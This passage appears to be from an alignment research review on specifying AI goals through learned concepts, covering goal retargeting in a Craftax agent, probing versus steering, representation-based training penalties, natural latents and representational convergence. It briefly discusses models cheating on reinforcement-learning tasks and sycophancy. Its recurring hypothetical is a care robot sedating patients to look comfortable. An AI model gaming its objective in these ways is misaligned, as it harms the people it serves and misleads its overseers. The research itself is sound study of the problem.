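Shah then asked which search the designers would retarget, since a planning system constantly sets itself smaller goals. Wentworth replied that they should change only the outermost search and let the system choose its own sub-goals. Shah found this architecture plausible, though he still expected real systems to depend more on specialised skills. He also preferred methods such as debate between AI systems for another reason, which was that they can make some use of a partial understanding of a network's internals,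 while retargeting needs a complete one.

Experiments on maze-solving networks are relevant to this dispute. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks to find cheese in a maze. The *n*th network trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right *n* × *n* squares. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues studied mainly the fifth network. They found that it represented a feature only imperfectly correlated with the true goal, and that changing this representation changed the agent's behaviour. This was an early demonstration that editing activations could redirect an agent, but it did not establish that the agent had a general search process, since going somewhere else in a maze may require very little planning.

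*Searching for Goals* tested Wentworth's idea in a richer setting. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained to play Craftax, a two-dimensional Minecraft-style game where players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The researchers trained linear probes to predict which of several goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the agent's raw observations, because a player's surroundings and inventory usually make the next goal obvious. Steering the agent along the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

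The experimenters had more success with the agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained copies of the agent a little further with a different reward, such as one for killing cows. Then they took the weights that had changed most and transplanted them into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights were enough for the original to do as well on the new task as the retrained copy.

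The experimenters are cautious about calling this retargeting. The transplanted weights seem to strengthen immediate responses, such as going for coal when it is near, rather than redirect a long-range plan. The weights also differed from goal to goal, with no common slot that could accept any goal. To get the weights, someone first had to write a reward for killing cows and train on it, so the reward still specified the goal. The experimenters suggest that agents built on language models may have learned goals for almost anything a designer would want, which would make the lack of a common slot less of a problem.

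*Searching for Goals* also cites studies showing that another agent without a built-in world model plans far ahead by searching from both ends of a problem, but retargeting wasn't feasible in that environment. So there is evidence for long-range search in one agent and for retargetable reflexes in another, but none here for a search process that accepts an arbitrary new goal.

### How sharp the concept is

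A designer who writes an AI system's own concept into its search process may be pointing too vaguely at the intended goal. Suppose an eighteenth-century altruist, trying to decide whether to eat meat, asks you whether animals have souls. The altruist is asking, imprecisely, about something real, perhaps whether animals can suffer. You could explain modern theories of welfare at length, or guess what the altruist wants to know and answer yes or no.

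A network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. If the care robot learned about pain to predict what nurses would write on charts, its training did little to make it distinguish comfortable patients from those too drowsy to complain. Its concept might roughly match the human one and still be useless for choosing between treatment and sedation. Retargeting would not improve the concept, because the method uses it as it is. Even designers with a perfect definition of pain could only select the closest match the network already contains.

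A vague concept may also develop in several directions as the system learns more, and the original edit doesn't determine which. One remedy is to make the selected concept part of the training signal from the start, so that training encourages the network to refine it. But this requires the designers to have a good specification of their own, and selecting a learned concept was appealing largely because they wouldn't need one.

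For a similar reason, Byrnes prefers concepts that a system can match to concrete situations. He rejects "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly, what people would want if they knew more and thought longer) because he has no idea what it would look like and doubts that a system could recognise it.

### Reading a concept and pushing towards it

Researchers usually find a concept direction with a probe, and they often reuse it to steer the model towards the concept by adding it to the activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tests whether the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best for steering towards it.

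They start with texts that express a concept and texts that don't. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for these two groups, the mean difference is

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀.

The difference between the group means, Δμ, does not account for how much texts within the same group vary. The covariance-adjusted discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the within-group covariance, gives less weight to directions in which those texts vary widely, so it usually separates the groups better.

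Suppose the care robot's activations had only two coordinates. Patients in pain differ from other patients by 2 on average in the first coordinate and by 1 in the second. Within each group, the coordinates vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The mean difference is (2, 1), while the discriminant is (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). The discriminant separates the groups by 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.2 for the mean difference. But pushing the activations along the discriminant hardly changes the first coordinate, where the group averages differ most.

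Sadeghi and Becker tried a series of directions between these two, given by (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ, where *I* is the identity matrix. The direction is close to the discriminant when λ is small and close to the mean difference when λ is large. They compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount, so that none could perform better just by disturbing the model more.

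The tests used three models (from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families) and two concepts (the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review). In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's preference for the true answer only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. Some directions between the best probe and the mean difference steered better still, but much of that advantage disappeared when the same texts were used for probing and steering.

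Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another with linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The transferred mean difference kept 44–93% of its steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases this was a smaller share than the probe kept. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance, and the maps may account for part of the loss. Still, the models seem more alike in how they detect a concept than in how they act on it, so similar probes in two models are weak evidence that a steering vector will work in both.

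These results matter differently for each plan. Byrnes's value function and a hand-written planner both read a concept in imagined outcomes without adding it to the activations, so a good probe might be what they need, provided it doesn't just track grimaces. Adding a vector has its own risk. With a "free of pain" direction added to its activations, the care robot might behave as though the patient were already comfortable and do nothing.

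A further test shows how much the effect of steering can depend on what the model was already inclined to do. Sadeghi and Becker steered the three models towards "unknown" on trivia questions, hoping they would decline to answer instead of answering wrongly. An uncertain error is a wrong answer that a model repeated in at most two of five further attempts, and a confident error is one it repeated in at least four. For both kinds of error, none of the attempts produced the right answer.

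| Model | Rise in declined answers, uncertain errors | The same, with a random direction | Rise in declined answers, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 44 points | 7 points | 5 points |
| Qwen | 30 points | 9 points | 4 points |
| Gemma | 18 points | 1 point | 2 points |

The direction clearly had a larger effect than a random push of the same size. But it mostly changed answers the model was uncertain about and had little effect on confident mistakes, where a warning would have been most useful.

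### Prompts against vectors

A designer with access to a network's internals can also write a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with methods that use the internals, testing hundreds of concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, an open language model. One task was to detect whether a concept appeared in a text, and some of the texts used a word for the concept in another sense. In the other task, the model had to include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer to an ordinary request.

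A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. All three ratings are needed because a strong enough push can make a model mention a bridge in every sentence without answering the question.

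For steering, prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning (further training on examples). For detection, methods that use the model's activations did best, including the plain mean difference. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that trains one direction for both tasks, and it was competitive on each. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on both. These are separate networks that learn, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a very large set of features, using only a few at a time. Other language models then usually label each feature.

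Better feature labels can improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They discarded features that had little influence on the model's output and chose a steering strength for each remaining feature. Steering with the autoencoders then came close to the performance of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but not to that of prompting. Part of the earlier failure therefore seems to have come from choosing the wrong features or steering strengths, rather than from defects in the concepts themselves.

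Jørgensen and Hansen note that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a fair complaint about the methods, but a designer who only wants a result has no reason to give up the advantage of that training. A more serious limitation is that the benchmark measures whether an answer includes a concept, and a robot can mention pain relief without relieving anyone's pain. Vectors look most useful where the system isn't acting on an instruction it has been given, or where the designer wants to detect a concept rather than request it.

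### Concepts as training signals

Designers can use a concept direction while they train a model, instead of steering the model after training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish what a model expresses from what it relies on. A model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, but its score shouldn't depend on the applicant's gender. A model that refuses a harmful request has to rely on recognising the harm, but shouldn't express harmful content in its answer.

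Both kinds of rule add a penalty to the ordinary training objective. If *R* measures how badly the model does its task and ω measures how far it breaks the rule, training minimises

*L* = *R* + λω,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty (and has nothing to do with the λ in the probing study). For expression, ω comes from a probe that reads what the model produces. For reliance, ω is the average square of an attribution, a number for how strongly the model's output responds to changes along the concept direction.

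Fel and colleagues tested a reliance rule on images in which every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. A classifier can't learn from the labels alone whether to use the bird or the background, which is the same ambiguity as with the coin and the end wall. With a penalty on the background direction, even on its worst group of test images, the classifier reached the highest accuracy that could be expected of it. Training required no pictures of water birds on land, but someone had to know that the background was the problem.

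In language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, another reliance rule reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, without changing the data or reducing the models' general abilities. Removing examples or adjusting the objective had not worked because the habit came from the overall pattern of the preference data rather than any single example. Expression rules reduced cheating on tasks that models learned through reinforcement learning without hurting honest performance, and the effect extended to another task. To reduce harmful answers, the experimenters used a mean difference taken from a frozen copy of the original model. Among equally useful models, this method led to less harm than using probes that they updated throughout training.

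The care robot's designers could penalise it for treating silence as comfort. Applying the penalty for every patient would discard real evidence, because a treated patient who doesn't complain is usually comfortable. Fel and colleagues also trained an image classifier on conditional rules. The designers might likewise apply the penalty only for sedated patients, though they would first have to think of sedation.

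All these rules specify what a model should not do. To specify what the robot should achieve, the designers would have to reward a high reading on "free of pain". If the robot's concept of a comfortable patient is broader than a nurse's, sedation could then spread as the wrong drawer did.

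## Whether people and AI systems form the same concepts

The care robot's concept of a comfortable patient may be broader than a nurse's, and stating the goal as a number, a sentence or a vector doesn't correct the difference. It would help the designers a lot if the robot and the nurses formed the same concept just by learning about the same patients.

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives some reason to expect that people and AI systems form the same concepts. Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of whatever information about one part of the world matters far away from it. For example, a container of gas holds too many molecules for anyone to track, but someone across the room needs to know little more than its temperature. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and many different kinds of mind arrive at roughly the same ones.

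For stating goals, it helps to separate three claims: the world has such summaries, different learners find them, and human values are built from them. A learner could ignore a good summary because its task doesn't require it. People and machines could also share every concept in physics and still mean different things by "justice".

The hypothesis can help even if values aren't natural abstractions. *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis?* suggests that values may take natural abstractions as inputs. How much pain a person should accept for an hour of clear-headedness may be a distinctly human judgement, even if any careful observer of patients would form the concepts "in pain" and "awake". The care robot's designers would then have to specify the trade-off, but not what pain is. If the robot had no concept of pain, they would have to define it using groans, pulse rates and complaints,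 and add an exception for every case they could think of, such as sedation.

### When one model translates into another

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) begin *Natural Latents* with a problem they credit to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Two models can make the same testable predictions and still have completely different internal structures, so agreement on predictions doesn't show that a variable in one model corresponds to anything in the other. In practice, though, concepts often seem to match. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out nearly all possible meanings before hearing the word.

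Wentworth and Lorell ask what would guarantee a match. They imagine two modellers, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two things, *X*₁ and *X*₂. The two agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but each explains the observations with a different latent variable. Alice wants to be sure that someone could compute her variable from Bob's, whichever one he uses.

The answer depends on two properties. A latent variable Λ mediates between the observations if they are independent given its value:

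P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).

If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two batches of rolls of a loaded die, the die's bias mediates between them, because the first batch helps to predict the second only by revealing something about the bias. The other property is redundancy, which means that the variable can be worked out from either observation alone, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). For example, any small patch of a bicycle's frame in a photograph may be enough to tell the bicycle's colour.

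A natural latent both mediates and is redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is close to a natural latent. It is redundant because it can be measured from any sizeable chunk of the gas. It mediates because, once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

The main theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Let *M* be a mediator and *R* a redundant variable, so that *R* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). Once the value of *M* is fixed, the observations *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. *R* therefore has only one possible value for each value of *M*.

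If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is redundant, so any mediator Bob uses will determine it. She needs no other information about his model. Among variables that mediate, only natural latents are guaranteed to be determined by whatever mediator Bob uses. He could use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, since it accounts for everything the two observations share, or he could use *X*₂. Both choices determine Alice's variable only if each observation alone determines it, which is the definition of redundancy.

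Wentworth and Lorell's theorems do not prove that the world contains natural latents. An exact natural latent exists only if the two observations are independent given some quantity that can be determined with certainty from either one alone. This condition is demanding, but Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate, and their theorems allow for error.

### A noisy monitor

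Suppose half of the care robot's patients are in pain. A specialist's examination always detects pain correctly, while a bedside monitor gives the wrong answer for a random 10% of patients. Let *B* be the fact of whether a patient is in pain, *X*₁ the result of the examination and *X*₂ the monitor's reading. *B* mediates exactly, because for a patient whose condition is known, the examination gives no further clue about whether the monitor is wrong. The examination also determines *B* exactly. The monitor leaves an uncertainty of

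H(*B* | *X*₂) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits,

compared with 1 bit for someone who has no information about the patient. This 0.47 is the redundancy error.

Wentworth and Lorell's approximate version of the theorem limits how uncertain someone who knows a mediator's value can be about the redundant variable. The limit is ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red is the error in redundancy. Here it is 0 + 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing, because the variable has only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with. Counting the redundancy errors of the two observations separately lowers the limit to 0 + 0.47 = 0.47 bits.

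No better limit is possible, because the robot could use the monitor's reading as its latent variable where a nurse uses pain. The two would still agree on the probability of every combination of examination and reading, so comparing their predictions would never reveal that their concepts differ. But anyone who translated the reading into a statement about pain would be wrong for one patient in ten.

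More evidence can reduce the error. Nine monitors with independent errors, treated as one observation, leave less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations this way, and give the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. Someone who sees the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first. But grouping helps the care robot only if the monitors fail independently, and heavy sedation can quiet a patient's groans, movements and complaints at the same time.

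### Applying the guarantee to the care robot

The theorem requires the nurses and the robot to agree only about the observations. They may well agree about ordinary patients, but a nurse who assumes the usual treatment expects a good report with probability 0.9, while a robot that knows it has sedated the patient expects one with probability 0.99. Hospitals would want such a robot partly because it predicts some things better than the staff can, but the theorem's requirement fails in those cases.

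Pain may also be far from redundant. In the earlier example, 90% of treated patients were free of pain, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether any one of them is in pain. A patient's report reduces this only to about 0.36 bits. Among sedated patients, 30% were free of pain, so the uncertainty is 0.881 bits. Only 1% of these patients complain, so even if everyone who complained was in pain, the reports would reduce the uncertainty only to 0.876 bits.

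Even when the theorem applies, it shows that a translation exists without providing it. If the robot's latent variable is the patient's entire record, the record might determine whether the patient is in pain, but working that out could take as much skill as diagnosing the patient from scratch. This is why the first section defined a world model as one that a simple function can read. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people and machines would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. In the diamond vault, the theorem might guarantee that a direct translator exists, but training could still produce a human simulator.

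Wentworth and Lorell argue only informally that learners actually use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, so a system with limited room for information has a reason to keep it and discard the rest. It is also the largest redundant variable, which makes it useful when some of the system's inputs are missing or misleading. These are reasonable grounds for expecting different learners to converge, but measurements are needed to show whether they do.

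### What trained networks have in common

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of neural networks grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. They argued that this happens because the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. They measured whether different networks learn the same structure. The claim that this structure comes from the world is their explanation of the results, not something they measured.

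To compare an image network with a language model, researchers use photographs with captions. The image network turns each photograph into a vector, and the language model does the same with each caption. Since the vectors may have different numbers of coordinates, researchers compare how the two networks arrange the items. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities, and equals 1 when the arrangements differ only by rotation and overall scale. For each item, the mutual nearest neighbour score finds the ten closest items in each network and measures how many appear on both lists.

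*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two ways in which larger networks can score higher without having more in common. With *n* items and vectors of *d* coordinates, the CKA of two unrelated networks is roughly proportional to *d*/*n*, so wider networks look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every pair of layers across two networks and report the best match, which favours deep networks because more pairs give more chances of a high score by luck. The neighbour score is much less sensitive to width. With 1,024 items, unrelated networks share on average 10/1,023 of their neighbours, or about 1%.

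Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items so that captions no longer matched their photographs. They repeated the comparison, including the search for the best layers, on many such shuffles and found the threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed. A raw score *s* becomes (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5, but 0.56 if τ is 0.1.

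They applied this correction to 204 pairings of a language model with an image network, using 1,024 photographs and texts from Wikipedia. For each measure, they calculated how closely similarity followed the language model's capability. The Procrustes distance in the table is the mismatch that remains after rotating one arrangement to fit the other as closely as possible.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation after correction |
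|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but much of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement came from the size of the networks. The convergence in neighbours remained after accounting for size. Networks with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbours, so this result supports a weaker version of the original hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues call this version Aristotelian, after Plato's student.

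CKA covers the whole arrangement and uses the sizes of the similarities, while the neighbour score does neither, so either difference could explain the results of their comparison. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances. The measure counts the links that two networks' minimum spanning trees share. A network's minimum spanning tree is the set of 1,023 links that joins all 1,024 items with the least total length. In all 204 pairings the overlap was greater than chance, and it generally rose with capability.

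You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. This seems right, but the tree is itself partly local, because it always includes the link between an item and its nearest neighbour. The two measures therefore count some of the same pairs, which may be one reason they rank the 204 pairings in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.968.

They then tested whether networks also agree on distances. Each shared link received a weight

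*w* = exp(−|log *D*₁ − log *D*₂| / τ),

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling, and τ now sets how strict the test is. The last two columns of the table show how much of the original score remained.

| τ | Weight of a link if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
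| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The test in the last row is extremely strict, giving almost no credit for a 10% difference, so the result is less dramatic than it looks. The figures are roughly what one would expect if the two networks' lengths for a shared link typically differed by 15–20%. This is only a rough reading, because the best pair of layers can change with τ. It matters more that similarity rose less and less with capability as the test became stricter. More capable networks group items more similarly, but there is much less sign that the distances between items also become more similar. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairings of video and text models.

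This matters for goal pointers that depend on distance, such as V-JEPA 2's goal photographs. Two planners given the same photograph could group the same scenes as similar and still choose different actions, because one places a spilled glass farther from the goal than a missing plate and the other does the opposite.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation for why different networks give an item the same neighbours but put items at different distances. In its model, an item's vector is a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute the item has, plus noise. The attributes are the same for every network, but the directions, weights and noise differ. Two patients who are groaning and sweating will be neighbours in any good network, because they share attributes. Their distance from a patient who is only sweating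 depends on the weight each network gives to groaning.

Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones. The noise appears to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that is a hundred times rarer would have about ten times as much. If the same is true of concepts, a robot and a nurse would agree more about ordinary pain than about the effects of a drug that few people have written about.

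Training on the same task can make networks represent things more similarly, though perhaps not all kinds of network. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of the same design to forecast what happens next in five simulated environments, but gave them different image encoders. When the encoders were transformers, the predictors' neighbourhoods generally became more alike during training. The predictor with a convolutional encoder, an older design, remained dissimilar from the others.

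The convolutional system was also the worst planner in four of the five environments, so it may have learned less. In the fifth, a maze, it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer-based systems, yet its representations were still the least similar, so lack of ability can't fully explain the difference. If a different image encoder design can lead two networks to form different representations on the same task, it would be rash to assume that a network and a human brain will form the same ones.

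### Shared concepts and different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) examined whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 models from 8 families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They divided each network at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Among 14 of the models, representational similarity, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

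The models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work similarly, while science and common sense questions can be solved in more than one way. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and say it needs independent testing.

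Another test examined whether the models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct also worked on other models with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on the test. The shared information was slight and had little effect on the models' behavior. This fits the earlier evidence that probes transfer between models better than steering directions do.

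Usama and Chang used CKA without Gröger and colleagues' correction, and their groups of hard and easy questions each contained only a little over 200, few enough for unrelated networks to score highly. In their control, untrained networks averaged 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Since untrained networks have learned no concepts, a high score doesn't by itself show that two networks have learned the same ones.

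The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is harder to explain by width, which inflates the scores of both early and late layers. But the drop doesn't show that the models reason differently. Late layers also prepare the output, and the models split text into different sets of tokens, so their late layers could differ even if the models reached the answer in the same way.

### What a shared pattern stands for

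Comparisons between networks show that their patterns are similar, but not what the patterns represent. Landau and Keren (2026) explain why in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light", so the person makes no mistake when a horse causes it. A theory of representation has to explain how the state can mean "dog" and still sometimes be wrong.

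Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't solve this problem, since badly lit horses may cause it there too. Two hospital robots could agree perfectly about which patients are alike, and the pattern they share could still stand for pain, for grimacing, or for what a nurse is likely to write. Landau and Keren accept that networks may converge on similar useful structures, but they object to treating this as evidence that networks are recovering the structure of reality.

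They look for a solution in theories that tie a state's meaning to its function. On the classical version, a state means "dog" because evolution preserved it for its usefulness in responding to dogs. Donald Davidson's Swampman is a well-known problem for this view. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate's brain states have no evolutionary history, so on this view they would mean nothing. Nicholas Shea answers that they would acquire meaning as the duplicate learned from its successes and failures. By the same reasoning, a trained network's states could have meaning even though networks did not evolve.

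On a theory like this, if the care robot learned to predict what nurses would write on charts, training preserved the pattern because it helped predict them. The pattern's function, and so perhaps its meaning, would be closer to "a nurse will record pain" than to "the patient is in pain". Landau and Keren also stress how the rest of the system uses a state, so a robot that had learned from patients' actual recovery might be more likely to have a concept of pain. To find out, engineers would have to trace what later parts of the network do with the pattern.

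Networks could also converge on a concept for reasons other than the structure of the world. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares this to evolution. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins evolved similar shapes because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. An octopus hunts in the same water but looks nothing like them, partly because it has no backbone. Likewise, learners that face similar data and similar pressure to compress it may form the same concepts, and a learner with a different design may form others. The 204 pairings were all between transformers, so they don't show whether a shared concept is one that any learner would find or one that suits transformers.

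One reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* replied that the distinction between its hypothesis and the natural abstraction hypothesis is unclear. The natural abstraction hypothesis already assumes some pressures on the learner, but only ones that nearly every mind faces, such as the need to predict well with limited resources. If learners also need similar bodies or training methods to form the same concepts, the natural abstraction hypothesis becomes weaker and less interesting.

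It can be hard to say what would count against the hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems with the same goals and the same freedom to explore, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera. If only the first formed a concept of blue, few people would take this as evidence that blue isn't a natural abstraction, because the cameras explain the difference. But differences in sensors, training data and design can explain away almost any disagreement. To be useful, the hypothesis would have to specify in advance which differences between learners should still allow them to form the same concepts, and these would have to include the difference between a nurse and a robot.

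### Comparing networks with people

Image classifiers can be compared directly with people, because both can be shown the same picture. The two mostly agree about which ordinary photographs show an apple, but their concepts of an apple differ. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* recounts that someone looking for a picture that misleads the classifier can alter an image of an apple so slightly that a person barely notices, and the classifier will confidently call it a toaster.

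Training design can reduce this difference. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the answer to stay the same across them. These classifiers could be misled only by changes that made sense to people. For example, a search for changes that would make the classifier see an elephant as a dinosaur coloured the elephant green and added spikes. The pictures came from the internet as before, but human-like concepts emerged only when the design included the extra requirement. This supports the claim that different learners can find the same concepts, but it also shows that ordinary data may not be enough.

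These results bear on whether natural abstractions are discrete. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a defender of the hypothesis argued that they roughly are, meaning that none lies arbitrarily close to another. On this view, a tribe on a tropical island may never form the concept of snow, but two people who have the concept can't have slightly different versions of it, even if their definitions differ. If so, a goal pointer only needs to be roughly right, because there is no other concept nearby for it to select. The ordinary classifier's "apple" looks like a counterexample, since it differs from the human concept but agrees with it on almost every photograph. A defender could answer that the classifier never learned the natural concept of an apple, but designers would then need a way to tell natural concepts from near copies.

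The same discussion also describes some evidence about how far people's concepts agree with each other. In a 2011 experiment, Shinkareva and colleagues recorded brain activity while people looked at pictures of tools and dwellings or read the words for them. For 8 of the 12 participants, a classifier trained on the other participants' word recordings could sort that person's picture recordings into tools and dwellings better than chance. The commenter who described the experiment suggested a similar comparison between brains and AI systems, in which the brain activity for a concept is mapped onto a network's activations.

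But people with similar brains can still form different concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, though it was sometimes imaginary, and the navigators had great trouble with Western maps. People seem to form many of their concepts around the tools they use and the work they do. A nurse's concept of comfort may likewise reflect a nurse's work on a ward, which differs from the robot's work.

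The claim that values are built from natural abstractions is most doubtful for moral concepts. One commenter thought the hypothesis more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", because the human concept of justice depends partly on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. Some parts of the concept might still be natural, such as the conditions under which strangers benefit from cooperating. A reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* similarly suggested that intelligent social primates would tend to arrive at the human idea of "good", but intelligent insects living in colonies might not.

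Unlike the insects, language models learn from what people write. A concept that influences what many people do helps predict their behavior, even if it began as an accident of human history. A model could therefore learn the human concept of good for the same reason it learns about apples. But it could also learn a similar concept, such as what people praise.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* considers Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model that has led some people to think training can find a fairly general concept of good. If that concept is natural, people have better grounds for trusting such a system with important decisions. If it resembles the human concept only under certain conditions, the two could agree in many everyday cases but disagree when important decisions depend on them. The author doesn't know which is true. Testing this is also harder than in the apple example, where anyone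 can see from the picture that the classifier is wrong, because when a person and a model disagree about whether an act is good, the person may be mistaken.

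## What becomes of a goal when the concepts behind it are replaced

The care robot and the nurses may share a concept of pain today, but the robot will keep learning, and its next theory of patients may not contain that concept. An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal is defined in terms of a model of the world that it has since replaced. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its first model, temperature depends on how atoms move. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent now predicts the world better, but its utility function assigns no value to the states it predicts, so it can't compare two plans.

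De Blanc thinks designers will want agents that run into this problem. Programmers can write a utility function by hand only for an ontology they understand, and an agent that has to keep that ontology forever won't be very powerful.

People change their theories of physics without forgetting what they want. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes this to high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs. Human values don't refer to the lowest level of description, so they can survive a complete change in what people believe about that level. Someone who wants the living room at 20 degrees has no reason to change the thermostat after reading about quantum mechanics. (Temperature is close to a natural latent, and such variables are good candidates for surviving a change of theory.)

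In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski makes a related argument against the view that a rational agent's preferences are a function from complete physical configurations of the universe to numbers. On that view, every revision of physics changes what the function has to apply to. Attaching value directly to statements such as "the room is warm" seems better, but science revises high-level concepts too, and the concept of pain is not obviously safer from revision than the concept of an atom.

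### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts and the model enters a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state determines the probability of each observation the agent might make. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix *A* holds the probabilities of the observations. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

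The translation uses a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over the old ones. If *U* is the old utility function, the utility of a new state *s* is

*U*₁(*s*) = Σᵢ φ(*i* | *s*) × *U*(*i*),

the average of the old utilities, weighted by how well each old state *i* matches *s*.

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one can translate the current state into old states with φ, apply the action in the old model, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. This should give nearly the same answer as the new model itself. The translated states should also lead to the same observations. He looks for the pair of maps that minimises

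Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

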